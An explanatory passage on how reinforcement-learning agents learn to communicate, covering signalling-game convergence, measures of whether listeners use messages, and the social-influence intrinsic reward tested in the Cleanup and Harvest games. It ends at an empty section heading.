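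The sender is a tabular Q-learner. It keeps a table with a reward estimate for each combination of state and message, updates each estimate when it uses that combination, and favours messages with higher estimates. The listener has access to the sender's current policy, so it does not have to learn from rewards. It calculates the average state given the message it received and answers with that average.

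Suppose the sender babbles, sending every message with probability 1/21 in every state, so the listener always answers 0.5. In state 0.8, each message then gives a loss of 0.09. If the probability of one message, M, happens to double in that state, the listener's best answer to M moves from 0.5 to about 0.514, and the loss from sending M in state 0.8 falls to 0.082. The sender's estimate of M's value in that state rises, so it sends M more often there, and the listener's answer to M moves closer to 0.8. In state 0.2, M is now worse than the other messages, so the sender uses it less there, and the babbling breaks down.

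This depends on the listener changing its answer as soon as a message carries any information. In the two-state game where state 1 has a probability of 0.9, a listener with the same knowledge would keep guessing "state 1" until some message was more than nine times as likely in state 2. Until then, small improvements in the code would not increase the sender's reward.

Learning can still end in an imperfect code. Calvano and colleagues show that the stable codes put neighbouring states into groups that share a meaning. The middle state is always on its own, and adjacent groups differ in size by at most one. With 21 states, the worst such code has groups of 1, 2, 3 and 4 states on each side of the middle. It loses 15/770, or about 2%, of what a perfect code would add to the reward, so every stable code achieves at least 98% of that gain. In 1,000 simulated runs from babbling, the final codes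 achieved between 98.0% and 99.5% of it. With more states, the guaranteed minimum approaches 100%.

These percentages are high partly because the penalty for confusing neighbouring states is small. The worst code sorts the states into only nine groups, so its messages carry about 3.0 of the 4.4 bits needed to identify the state. If only exact answers counted, as in the urn game, the same code would succeed 43% of the time.

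Several of the assumptions fail for a pair of neural networks. The guarantee covers a listener that responds perfectly in every round, and an extension covers one that learns faster than the sender, but when two networks train side by side, the listener has no such speed advantage. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a listener that lags behind could make communication collapse into babbling. A table also keeps its estimates separate, whereas a network uses the same weights for many situations, so learning from one image changes its responses to others. Finally, the theorem describes where learning ends up if it converges, with step sizes that shrink on a suitable schedule and some exploration that never stops, but network training usually ends after a fixed budget.

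Agents can learn to communicate without the perfect listener, at least in a small game. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023), both agents learned with tables and the same learning rate. The game had six states, six messages and eleven possible answers. All the runs in the main experiment converged, most of them to an equilibrium, and the agents communicated substantially when their interests were close enough. Their starting estimates were random, and in further simulations the choice of starting estimates did not matter. Reducing exploration more slowly made an equilibrium more likely.

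The agents had plenty of time, however. A typical run took about 800,000 rounds, and the sender's table had only 36 entries, so the sender visited each entry roughly 22,000 times on average.

### Summing digits and hunting for treasure

Eccles and colleagues tested networks on two tasks. In the first, the digit task, the listener must name the sum of its own digit and the sender's. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the sum is right and 0 otherwise. They learn independently with REINFORCE, so the sender has to learn both to recognise digits and to communicate from this one reward.

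With 0 successes in 50 unaided runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0% to 7%.

The arithmetic of the task creates an extra obstacle. If all digits are equally common, a listener that always answers 9 is right 10% of the time, because ten of the hundred possible pairs add up to 9. A listener that uses only its own digit or only the sender's can do no better. To beat 10%, it must combine the two, which requires informative messages. In the two-state game, the listener can benefit from an informative message straight away. Here it must also learn to read its own image, which brings no extra reward until it uses the messages as well.

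The second task, Treasure Hunt, takes place on a grid with a horizontal tunnel near the top and another near the bottom. Four vertical tunnels lead down from the top tunnel and stop just short of the bottom one. A treasure lies at the bottom of one of the vertical tunnels. Each agent sees only a 5 × 5 square around itself. One agent moves along the bottom tunnel, where it can see the treasure but cannot reach it. The other starts in the top tunnel and can reach the treasure, but without messages it has to search the vertical tunnels one by one. Each agent sends one of five symbols at every step. When the second agent collects the treasure, both agents get a reward of 1 and a new treasure appears in a random tunnel. An episode lasts 500 steps.

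A run counted as successful if its final reward was above 13, the highest that any of 50 runs without communication had achieved. Without help, 14 of 50 runs (28%) succeeded. Those runs averaged 14.67, and the average over all 50 was 12.45, so the other 36 must have averaged about 11.6. The successful pairs therefore collected about three more treasures per episode than the rest.

In many runs where the agents did communicate, they learned only a partial code. In some, the agent at the bottom reported only whether the treasure was in one particular tunnel, and if it wasn't, its partner had to search the other three. This is a bottleneck like those in the larger signalling games, because one signal covers three locations.

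Agents may start learning more easily in Treasure Hunt than in the digit task because each skill is useful on its own. An agent that learns to find its way around collects more treasure even without messages, and a signal about a single tunnel then saves some searching. In the digit task, no single skill raises the reward. Differences in the agents' networks and training methods may also matter, so the comparison does not show that this is the cause.

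### A fragile one-bit channel

In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) report similar difficulties in a task where two agents must reach two different goals on a grid. At each step, each agent sends its partner one bit, which arrives at the next step. The only training signal is a shared reward of 1 for success, with small penalties for meeting at the same goal and for taking time.

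On a 6 × 6 grid, agents that could see everything succeeded 89.4% of the time, and 88.6% of the time when the experimenters replaced every message with 0. Agents with limited vision succeeded 31.9% of the time with messages and 30.3% without. The agents' movements varied with the messages they received, but differences in success this small may be due to chance.

The channel seems to help more on larger grids, but it is hard to say how much of this benefit comes from the information in the messages. With vision limited to two cells, agents with the one-bit channel succeeded 30.8% of the time on a 10 × 10 grid and 12.2% on a 15 × 15 grid, while agents trained without a channel never succeeded on either. Two silent agents should sometimes find the goals just by searching, so a success rate of zero suggests that the agents without a channel failed to learn the basic task.

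Changing the channel or the task often prevented learning. The agents learned when they sent one symbol per step with two or three possible values. With five values, or with two binary symbols per step, their success rate stayed below 1%. They also failed when each agent could see only its partner's goal, which made communication necessary for success. Hill and colleagues suggest that a larger message space adds noise and makes it harder to work out which message led to a reward.

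The size of the message space cannot be the whole explanation. In the same study, a second design used messages with eight parts, each with eight possible values, allowing almost 17 million messages. It succeeded 99.9% of the time on the 10 × 10 grid and 96.5% on the 15 × 15 grid. Each agent used a learned model to predict its own next three steps and compressed the prediction into a message. This process tied the messages to the sender's plans, so the agents did not have to discover that relationship through reward alone.

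### What separates the two sets of results

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that game theorists usually ask whether an informative code is an equilibrium, while reinforcement learning researchers ask whether gradient descent will find such a code. It argues that a code will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium, although Calvano and colleagues found informative codes that keep changing when the agents' interests conflict. In the shared-reward tasks here, a perfect code is an equilibrium, so only the second question is hard.

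The convergence results come from games where agents only have to learn to communicate. They know exactly which state or message they face, receive the reward immediately, and record what worked in separate urns or table entries. In the network experiments, agents also have to learn to interpret images or move around a grid. In Treasure Hunt, a message may affect the reward only after dozens of other choices.

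Another difference is how soon a weak code improves rewards. In the urn game, any matching bias produces more correct guesses, and in the Crawford–Sobel game, the listener's answer shifts with the slightest evidence. Both advantages disappear when the listener has a good default action that weak evidence cannot overturn, or needs a second skill before it can use the message. Long training also matters, because tiny gains become visible only over many rounds. Continued exploration by the listener matters too.

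Neural networks can meet these conditions. Chauhan and Bera's ground vehicle learned from reward alone to follow the drone's messages almost every time. It had no other information about the goal, so it could not act well without them. Their two robot arms already succeeded about half the time without messages, and the same kind of learner gained much less from messages in that task.

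## How to tell whether messages change the listener's behaviour

The two robot arms gained little from their learned channel, and the reward alone does not show why. The listener may have ignored good messages, or the sender may have sent poor ones. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that informative signals do not guarantee communication, because the listener can ignore them. In the two-state game, a pair with an informative sender and a listener that ignores it has $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so its average reward is zero.

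### Counting which messages go with which actions

Speaker consistency is the mutual information between a sender's message $m$ and the sender's own next action $a$:

$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} P(a,m)\,\log\frac{P(a,m)}{P(a)\,P(m)}.$$

Researchers estimate $P(a,m)$ by counting how often each message and action occur together over many episodes. A high score means that the messages reveal what the sender is about to do, which is one form of positive signalling. The score misses senders that report something other than their own plans. In the two-state game, for example, the sender takes no action besides sending, so even a perfect code has no speaker consistency. The formula also contains nothing about the listener.

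Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula, except that $a$ is the *listener's* next action. It can detect listening, but because it pools all situations, it can miss responses that depend on the situation. Suppose a sender truthfully announces "1" or "2", each half the time. In half the games the listener earns more by choosing the same number, and in the other half by choosing the other one, and it can see which kind of game it is in. This listener uses every message, but after either message it chooses 1 in half the games and 2 in the rest, so the pooled score is zero. Lowe and colleagues describe a similar case with randomly drawn payoffs.

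A positive coordination score is sufficient evidence of listening only if nothing else links the message to the listener's action. If both agents can see rain, the sender may report it and the listener may take an umbrella. The score is then high even if the message never arrives.

### Matrix games with random payoffs

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on matrix games, in which two agents each choose an action and each agent's payoff table gives its reward for every pair of actions. The tables differ, so the agents' interests only partly overlap, and both agents see both tables. They take turns to send one message each, then act at the same time. The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent, with 4, 6 or 10 possible messages.

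When the payoff tables stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. The experimenters then drew new random payoffs each round, which made the other agent's behaviour harder to predict. Speaker consistency in the 2×2 games rose to 0.202, compared with 0.001 for random messages. The scores use natural logarithms, so the maximum for two equally common actions is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. One agent's messages clearly signalled its next action, and the pair seemed to have learned to communicate.

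In a second version, the program replaced every message with a random one before delivery, throughout training. The message an agent chose could therefore not affect the other agent, but speaker consistency was still 0.198.

| Training | Consistency, 2×2 | Consistency, 4×4 | Consistency, 8×8 | Reward, 2×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Delivered messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
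| Message layer left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

The bottom row points to the cause. In the normal design, the payoffs pass through shared layers, and then one output layer chooses the action and another chooses the message. Each output layer can divide the shared representation only with straight boundaries. To choose good actions, the agent must therefore learn shared layers that put games where action 1 is best in one region and games where action 2 is best in another. The message layer uses the same representation, so almost any boundary it draws will also tend to separate the two groups. Messages therefore correlate with the action even when the message layer's weights are random.

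With separate networks, most of the correlation went away. Lowe and colleagues write that it disappeared completely, but the 4×4 score of 0.124 is still about 15 times the score for random messages. They found the same overall pattern when agents played repeatedly and remembered the last five rounds. They expect the pattern could occur wherever messages and actions share layers, which is a common design, though they do not claim it happens often.

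The listeners did not use this accidental information because they could already see both payoff tables, which gave them about as much information as the message did. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks to predict an agent's action with and without its message as an input, and leaving out the message did not significantly reduce accuracy.

### Adding, removing and replacing messages

Another approach is to train one group of agents with a channel and another without, then compare their rewards. A clearly higher reward with the channel is good evidence that the agents use it. But agents can also coordinate through a fixed convention, such as always meeting in the same place, in which case the channel may not increase the reward even if they use it.

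The comparison also depends on both groups learning the rest of the task equally well. Hu and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated predators that search a grid for prey and exchange messages over an unreliable radio link. Average reward was −2.55 without communication and −1.11 with it, and they report this gain as a measure of positive listening. However, their training method also uses the record of who received whose messages to divide credit among the agents, so turning on the channel may improve training in ways unrelated to the messages' content. One example run gives more direct evidence of listening, because a blind predator turned towards the prey one step after a partner reported finding it.

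A fall in reward does not prove that agents ignore messages either, because agents that respond to confusing messages can do worse than agents that receive none. In a harder version of the same task, agents using an existing communication method took 43.0 steps to catch the prey, while agents using a similar method without messages took 25.0.

(The names of the measures also vary. Hu and Krishnamachari use "speaker consistency" for how similar the messages about the same event are to each other, which is different from the mutual information above.)

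A quicker test is to remove the messages from trained agents. Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on it, because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. A listener that has never received a blank message may fail when it gets one, even if the real messages contained nothing useful.

Replacing a message with another that the listener knows avoids much of this problem. Eccles and colleagues did this in Treasure Hunt, where one agent can see the treasure and the other can reach it. They took a trained pair and, after 100 steps, replaced every message with the symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. In a typical run, the second agent reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 with the original messages. In their best run, the times were 41 and 85 steps. This is strong evidence of listening, because only the messages had changed.

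Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, used replacement to separate two effects that removal mixes together. Their agents are language models that pass internal states to each other instead of text. They compared the listener's accuracy in three conditions: with the real message ($U_{\text{real}}$), with a message the sender had produced for a different problem ($U_{\text{other}}$), and with no message ($U_0$). The total effect is then

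$$U_{\text{real}} - U_0 = (U_{\text{other}} - U_0) + (U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{other}}).$$

The first part is the effect of receiving any message of that kind, and the second is the effect of the message being about the right problem. With a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, receiving a message about another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 percentage points, and having the right content raised it by 5.17. The total effect was only −1.00 points because the two effects nearly cancelled, so the total alone would suggest that the messages hardly mattered.

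On competition mathematics the same model gained 15.00 points from the channel, but 8.33 of them came from messages about the wrong problem, so the total gain can be misleading. The exact sizes may not generalise, because the samples were small (100 school problems and 60 competition problems) and both effects had the opposite sign when an 8-billion-parameter model was tested on the school problems.

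### Causal influence of communication

The causal influence of communication (CIC) looks at the listener's action probabilities instead of its reward. The experimenter holds the situation fixed, gives the listener each possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities change. If $o_i$ is what the agents observe in game $i$, then

$$\mathrm{CIC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_m \pi_S(m \mid o_i)\; D\big(\pi_L(\cdot \mid o_i, m)\,\big\|\,\bar\pi_L(\cdot \mid o_i)\big).$$

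Here $\pi_S$ and $\pi_L$ are the sender's and listener's policies, and $\bar\pi_L$ is the listener's average behaviour in that game, with each message weighted by how likely the sender is to send it. CIC measures the listener's response within each game, then averages over games. In the example where the listener sometimes matches the announced number and sometimes does the opposite, CIC is 0.69, while instantaneous coordination is zero. CIC also avoids the umbrella problem, because the weather stays the same while the message changes.

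By this formula, a listener that ignores its messages scores zero. However, the minima that Lowe and colleagues report for their matrix games are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, which are the numbers of available messages. Their program probably treated all messages as equally likely and left out one factor of the message probability, since that would add exactly these amounts.

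If so, subtracting the minima from the reported averages gives the real influence, which is 0.022 in the 2×2 games, 0.005 in the 4×4 games and 0.000 in the 8×8 games. The largest is about 3% of the maximum for two actions. The conclusion that the messages had almost no effect still holds, but a reader who took 1.386 at face value would think the opposite, because in *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), for example, a CIC of 1.0 means that the listener is extremely sensitive to messages.

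A high CIC is not always necessary for positive listening, at least with the formula above, although Lazaridou and Baroni report that it is both necessary and sufficient. If a pair uses a perfect code in the two-state game, the sender always sends X in state 1. The listener's average behaviour in that state is then the same as its response to X, so the divergence between the two is zero. The same happens in state 2, so CIC is zero even though the pair communicates perfectly. Weighting every possible message equally, whatever the sender would actually do, fixes this and raises the score to 0.69.

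The formula also looks only at the listener's next action, so it misses a message that matters ten steps later, or one that makes sense only in combination with others. Eccles and colleagues extend it to all past messages by comparing two entropies:

$$\mathrm{CIC}(x_t) = H(a_t \mid x'_t) - H(a_t \mid x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is everything the listener has observed, done and received, and $x'_t$ is the same history without the messages. To estimate the first term, they run the listener's own network on the same history with zeros in place of the messages, and train it so that this output predicts the action probabilities the listener has when it does receive them. (They also use a similar quantity to train the listener.)

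### A stall or a task that needs no messages

A CIC near zero can mean that learning has stalled, or that the listener has nothing to gain from the messages. To tell these apart, compare the best reward the listener could earn if it also knew what the sender observes, $o_S$, with the best it could earn from its own observation, $o_L$:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[r \mid o_S, o_L, a]\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[r \mid o_L, a]\Big].$$

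In the game with two equally likely states, $V$ is 1. If one state has a probability of 0.9, $V$ falls to 0.2. In the digit task, $V$ is 0.9, because a perfect score is 1 and a listener can get 0.1 without messages, so the 50 unaided runs that failed there had stalled. In the matrix games, $V$ is zero because the listener already sees everything the sender sees. At most, a message could reveal which action the sender had picked at random.

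The measures that Eccles and colleagues used to track the missing learning signals cannot distinguish a stall from a task that needs no messages. They hold the partner fixed, so they are low in both cases.

In complicated tasks, researchers can estimate $V$ by giving the listener the missing information directly or by writing a sender by hand. Chauhan and Bera's hand-written sender helped the robot arms far more than the learned senders did, so the learned messages helped only a little because the agents had failed to learn better ones.

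*Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (Turkcan, 2026) tested whether delivering agents' messages improved results in several tasks. In one, language models control the traffic lights at sixteen intersections. When an accident blocks a street, only the next intersection downstream can see it, but the intersections upstream need to hold back traffic. In ten severe scenarios, delivering the messages cut the average delay by 23.6 seconds per person, from roughly 380 seconds. In three grid tasks, each agent could already see what it needed to decide, and delivering the messages made no clear difference. Even messages that told other agents where to move did not help in a pursuit task, where agents made 1.12 captures per episode with them and 1.16 without.

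Turkcan concludes that communication helps when the acting agent cannot observe the information it needs and another agent can send it. The grid tasks support this well, but hidden information does not guarantee a large benefit. Turkcan chose the severe scenarios before testing the language models, because messages had helped a hand-built controller there. Over all 70 scenarios, that controller gained only 2.1 seconds from messages, and the two smaller language models showed no clear gain beyond that.

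Turkcan also counts mathematics problems as hidden-information tasks, which is less convincing because every agent sees the whole problem and lacks only another agent's solution. With 32 agents, sharing a hint and letting the less confident agents revise their answers raised accuracy from 59.0% to 72.2% for one model. The comparison group had neither hints nor revisions, so some of the gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the hint.

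Zhang and Emu controlled for this problem by having the listener generate a message for itself with the same amount of computation. On the school problems, the sender's message did no better than the listener's own, so the content was useful but did not need to come from another agent.

For agents that talk about objects around them, *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) uses a simpler check, counting how often a message mentions something the receiver has not seen. Such a message could be useful, but the count does not show whether the receiver acted on it. It also treats a repeated message as new until the receiver sees the object itself.

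### Listeners that reject a message

Peters (2025), in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, objects that CIC captures whether a listener follows orders but overlooks the listener's ability to assess, reject or reinterpret a message. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024), which Peters co-wrote, makes a similar criticism of listening measures in general.

A listener that always does the opposite of what it hears has as high a CIC as one that obeys, so "order-following" is not quite the right description of what CIC measures. But the objection is right that CIC doesn't distinguish a listener that rejects messages for good reason from one that can't receive them. When one state has a probability of 0.9 and the sender's code is only 80% accurate, the best listener ignores the message. Its CIC is zero, the same as for a listener whose message input is disconnected.

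Reporting CIC separately for different situations would help distinguish a listener that weighs the evidence from one that responds weakly to every message, since the two could have the same average. Suppose the listener has its own view of the state, which is sometimes clear and sometimes blurred. A listener that weighs the evidence should follow a fairly reliable message when its view is blurred and reject it when its view is clear, so its CIC would be high in the first case and near zero in the second. A listener that obeys every message would score high in both.

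## How the influence reward works

Researchers can use a measure of listening to test trained agents or to reward agents during training. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) did the latter in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their influence reward is nearly the same quantity as CIC. It is meant to encourage the sender to look for messages that get a response before those messages bring any task reward.

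Intrinsic motivation refers to extra rewards that do not come from the task. A curiosity reward, for example, encourages an agent to seek new situations, and an empowerment reward encourages it to gain control over its future surroundings. *Intrinsic Social Motivation via Causal Influence in Multi-Agent RL* (2018), an earlier version of the work, describes influence as a social kind of empowerment because the sender gains control over another agent's behaviour.

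### From a message to a reward

Suppose the sender has just sent message X. As in the CIC test, the training program runs the listener's network on X and then on each counterfactual message, meaning a message the sender could have sent instead, with everything else held fixed. Averaging the action probabilities over all the messages, including X, gives the listener's behaviour as it would look to someone who did not know which message had arrived. The influence reward is the KL divergence of the actual probabilities from this average:

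$$I(m) = D\big(\pi_L(\cdot \mid m, z)\,\big\|\,\bar\pi_L(\cdot \mid z)\big), \qquad \bar\pi_L(a \mid z) = \sum_{m'} p(m' \mid z)\,\pi_L(a \mid m', z).$$

Here $z$ is everything the listener observes and remembers apart from the message, and $p(m' \mid z)$ is the probability that the sender sends $m'$. The sender's total reward is $\alpha E + \beta I$, where $E$ is the task reward and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

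For example, suppose the listener goes left with probability 0.9 after X and 0.3 after Y, and otherwise goes right. If both messages have equal weight, the average probability of going left is 0.6. With natural logarithms, the rewards are

$$I(X) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.226, \qquad I(Y) = 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.6} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} \approx 0.184.$$

Both messages change the probability by 0.3, but X gets a larger reward because it leaves the listener closer to certainty. Neither reward depends on whether left was the better choice.

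Equal weights are a simplification of the original formula, which weights each counterfactual message by the sender's probability of sending it. If the sender sends X 90% of the time, the average probability of going left rises to 0.84. Sending X then earns the sender only 0.015, because X is what the listener usually hears, while sending Y earns 0.724. The reward therefore encourages the sender to use its rarer messages more often. A sender that learned from this reward alone would settle at sending X about 53% of the time, where both messages earn 0.206. It could do this by choosing messages at random with those odds, without looking at the state.

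The reward also depends on what information the weights take into account. Suppose the sender uses a perfect code in the two-state game and sends X because the state is 1. The formula above bases the weights on what the listener knows, which does not include the state, so X and Y are equally likely and X earns $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If the weights instead came from the sender's policy in state 1, where X has a probability of 1, the reward would be zero, for the same reason that CIC is zero for a perfect code. This can happen when the sender has to estimate its influence from its own view, and a sender that never varies its message in a given situation would then earn nothing.

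### Why the average reward is a mutual information

Averaging the influence reward over the sender's messages gives

$$\sum_m p(m \mid z)\, I(m) = \sum_{m,a} p(m \mid z)\,\pi_L(a \mid m, z)\,\log\frac{\pi_L(a \mid m, z)}{\bar\pi_L(a \mid z)} = \sum_{m,a} p(m,a \mid z)\,\log\frac{p(m,a \mid z)}{p(m \mid z)\,p(a \mid z)}.$$

The first step expands the KL divergence. The second multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $p(m \mid z)$ and uses the fact that $p(m \mid z)\,\pi_L(a \mid m, z)$ is the joint probability of the message and the action. The result is the mutual information between the sender's message and the listener's action in situation $z$.

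In the example with equal weights, the average reward is $(0.226 + 0.184)/2 \approx 0.205$. This equals the drop in the entropy of the listener's action when an observer learns the message, from 0.673 to an average of 0.468.

If the sender's reward were the mutual information, every message would earn the same amount, and the sender could not tell which had the larger effect. Jaques and colleagues therefore expected a separate reward for each message to be easier to learn from. They also tried other ways of comparing the listener's probabilities and report that the choice made little difference.

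One alternative, pointwise mutual information, uses only the action the listener takes. After X, the sender earns $\ln(0.9/0.6) \approx 0.405$ if the listener goes left, but loses 1.386 if it goes right. The average is still 0.226. The KL divergence gives the sender that average every time, so it avoids the noise from the listener's random choice.

### What the calculation requires

To compute how the listener would have responded to an unsent message, the program needs the listener's network, current observation and memory. A central program with access to every agent can provide all three. This requires less than DIAL because the program uses only the network's output and no derivatives. The sender also does not need access to the other agents' rewards.

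Agents with different owners might not allow even this much access. For them, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a model of other agents, made of extra network layers that learn to predict what the others will do next. The model receives the agent's own view and everyone's current actions, and it trains on the actions the others then take. To estimate its influence, the agent feeds the model actions it could have taken and compares the predictions. An agent gets the reward only when the agent it is trying to influence is in view, because the predictions are likely to be better then. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage agents to stay close together.

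With a learned model, the reward depends on predicted influence, so if the model wrongly predicts a response, the agent earns a reward for influence it does not have. The experiments used this model only for influence through visible actions, so the results for messages come from training with access to the listener's network.

In the messaging experiment, every agent is both a sender and a listener. At each step, it sends one symbol, which all the others receive at the next step. Its network processes its view through shared layers and a memory, then splits into two output heads. The action head learns from the task reward alone, while the message head learns from both the task reward and the influence reward. A listener therefore earns more for following a message only if doing so increases its task reward. But because the heads share earlier layers, training one can also change the information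 available to the other.

The weight on influence, $\beta$, starts low and rises steadily to its full value. The gradual increase is especially useful when agents rely on a model of other agents, because that model predicts badly at first. Where agents influenced each other through actions, the best schedules lasted 40 to 226 units, apparently millions of steps, in training runs of 300 to 500 million steps. For messages, the best schedules lasted 1 unit in one game and 8 in the other, so the influence reward reached full strength almost at once.

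### Cleanup and Harvest

The experiments used two games that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues describe in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In both, five agents move around a grid, and each gets a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. An agent sees only the area around itself. It can fire a fining beam, which reduces its own reward by 1 and takes 50 from any agent the beam hits.

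In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and waste builds up in a separate river. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and stop growing above a certain level. Each episode starts just above that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. But an agent cannot collect apples while it is cleaning, and it earns more by staying in the field while others clean.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. If the agents collect every apple in an area, nothing grows there again. Each agent does best in the short run by collecting as fast as it can, but the group earns more over the 1,000 steps of an episode if everyone holds back.

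Hughes and colleagues checked that these games are dilemmas by training agents under altered rules. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean, and in Harvest, they stopped some agents from collecting apples in sparse areas. The resulting rewards confirmed that an individual can gain by acting selfishly even though the group does better when everyone cooperates. Researchers still use games of this kind, and *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) introduced versions in which agents differ in their abilities or rewards.

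In these games, each agent is rewarded only for the apples it collects itself, so the group's total can rise either because agents have better information or because they behave less selfishly. The total alone isn't enough to tell which.

A simpler game shows how rewarding influence can lead one agent to help another without any messages. One agent starts locked in a box, and another can either let it out or keep collecting apples from an unlimited supply. Agents rewarded only for collecting apples opened the box in 0% of episodes, while agents that also received the influence reward opened it in 88%. Opening the box changes what the trapped agent does next, so the influence reward jumps when the box opens. In this game, the most influential action also happened to be helpful.

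### How the agents scored

Jaques and colleagues trained the agents with A3C, a policy gradient method. For each method, they searched at random through hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and $\beta$ that the researcher chooses before training. They then took the best setting and reported five runs with different random seeds, along with 99.5% confidence intervals. These were the groups' final total rewards:

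| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C with task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Inequity-averse agents lose reward when their earnings differ from those of the others, so they have to see what everyone earns. Influence agents do not need this information, but in each of the two games at least one version of them beat the inequity-averse agents, though no single version did so in both.

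The confidence intervals account for differences between seeds, but not for the advantage of picking the best setting after seeing the results. If a researcher tries twenty equally good settings, the highest average will typically be about 1.9 standard errors above the true value, compared with 1.2 for the best of five. The influence agents had more hyperparameters to tune than the A3C agents, which gave them more chances to score well by luck. Jaques and colleagues partly addressed this by searching equally widely over the hyperparameters that the methods shared. They also compared the five best settings for each method, with five seeds each, and the influence agents still performed better.

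The Harvest results exclude any run in which an agent never learned to collect apples. Such a run can produce a very high total reward because one fewer agent is depleting the supply. Excluding these runs is sensible, but it means the results describe only runs in which every agent learned.

As a further check, they multiplied each total by a measure of equality, 1 minus the Gini coefficient. If five agents earn 200 each, the score is 1,000, but if one of them earns all 1,000, the score is 200. Influence agents still had the highest scores. By contrast, rewarding agents directly for the others' apples raised the total in both games but left earnings very unequal. In Cleanup, every setting with a total above 20 left at least one agent with zero or negative earnings.

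### Influence through actions

The first experiment had no message channel. Some agents chose their actions first, and the others saw those actions before choosing their own. The control agents also saw the actions but received no influence reward. Seeing the actions helped, and adding the influence reward eventually led to a significantly higher total in both games.

The best setting in Cleanup used a single influencing agent, which developed a simple code. It moved across the map only to go after an apple, and otherwise turned left on the spot. Another agent that could not see the apples could therefore tell from a step to the right that one had appeared, and an agent that had been cleaning the river could tell from a left turn that there were no apples yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance bees use to signal the location of food.

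The example is persuasive because the second agent lacked exactly the information that the movements revealed. But it comes from selected moments in a high-scoring run, so it does not show how often such codes emerged. The best setting in Cleanup also rewarded agents for *being* influenced, which makes this result less relevant to senders whose listeners have no such incentive. The other two experiments did not use this reward.

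### Influence through messages

The second experiment is closest to the original problem. The influence agents and the controls had a message channel and the same network design, but the controls' message heads learned from task reward alone. The influence agents earned significantly more reward in both games.

The table of final scores does not include these controls. The influence agents scored almost twice as high in each game as A3C agents without a channel, but that difference combines the effects of the channel and the influence reward. Only the comparison with the controls isolates the effect of the reward.

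The best setting that a random search found in Cleanup had $\alpha = 0$ for the message head, so that head learned only from influence, with no reward for apples. The group still did better than the controls. Jaques and colleagues conclude that influence alone can be enough to train an effective message policy. The result fits this conclusion if "alone" refers only to the message head, because the action heads still learned from apples, and the listeners could therefore learn which messages were worth following. Since a random search doesn't test every setting, a small amount of task reward might have worked as well or better.

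In Harvest, the best setting kept the task reward at full weight and set $\beta$ to 4.825. If a listener responded as in the left-or-right example, the sender would receive an average influence reward of about 0.99 per step, nearly as much as for an apple. Influence therefore made up a large part of the reward that trained this message head.

The influence agents' messages were also more closely related to the sender's own actions than the controls' messages were. Lowe and colleagues later showed that shared layers can create such a relationship by accident. The controls had the same shared layers, so the layers alone do not explain the difference. However, the difference does not show that listeners used the messages.

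The controls' messages had almost no relationship with the listener's next action, while the influence agents' messages were strongly related to it only at moments of high influence. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average influence reward is the mutual information between message and action, so choosing moments of high influence tends to select moments when the two are related.

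Influence came in short bursts, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues interpret this as selective listening, in which agents follow a message only when it helps them. That is plausible, but bursts could also occur if the messages were equally useful all the time, because an agent that is undecided between two actions is easier to sway than one with an obvious best choice.

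### Influence with a model of other agents

In the third experiment, each agent used its own model to estimate its influence. Training lasted 500 million steps instead of 300 million, to give the models time to learn. The control agents had the same model and learned to make the same predictions, but received no reward based on them.

The influence agents again did better than the controls. In Cleanup they scored 392, the highest of any method in the table. But the controls also did well there, so part of the improvement over plain A3C came from learning to predict the other agents. Learning to make such predictions can train the shared layers to pick out useful features of the game, even without an influence reward. The agents also trained for longer than in the first two experiments, so the scores are hard to compare directly.

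In Harvest, the same method scored 588, better than A3C's 485 but far below the 1,073 for influence through actions with central access. One possible reason is that an agent's model has to estimate what the other agent can see and remember, whereas the central program has direct access to both.

Other researchers have since adapted the idea. In *PIMAEX* (2025), for example, agents reward one another for influence that leads to discovering new situations. A master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested intrinsic motivation with another learning algorithm, PPO, and found no conclusive effect, but it did not tune the hyperparameters.

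### Agents that respond more also earn more

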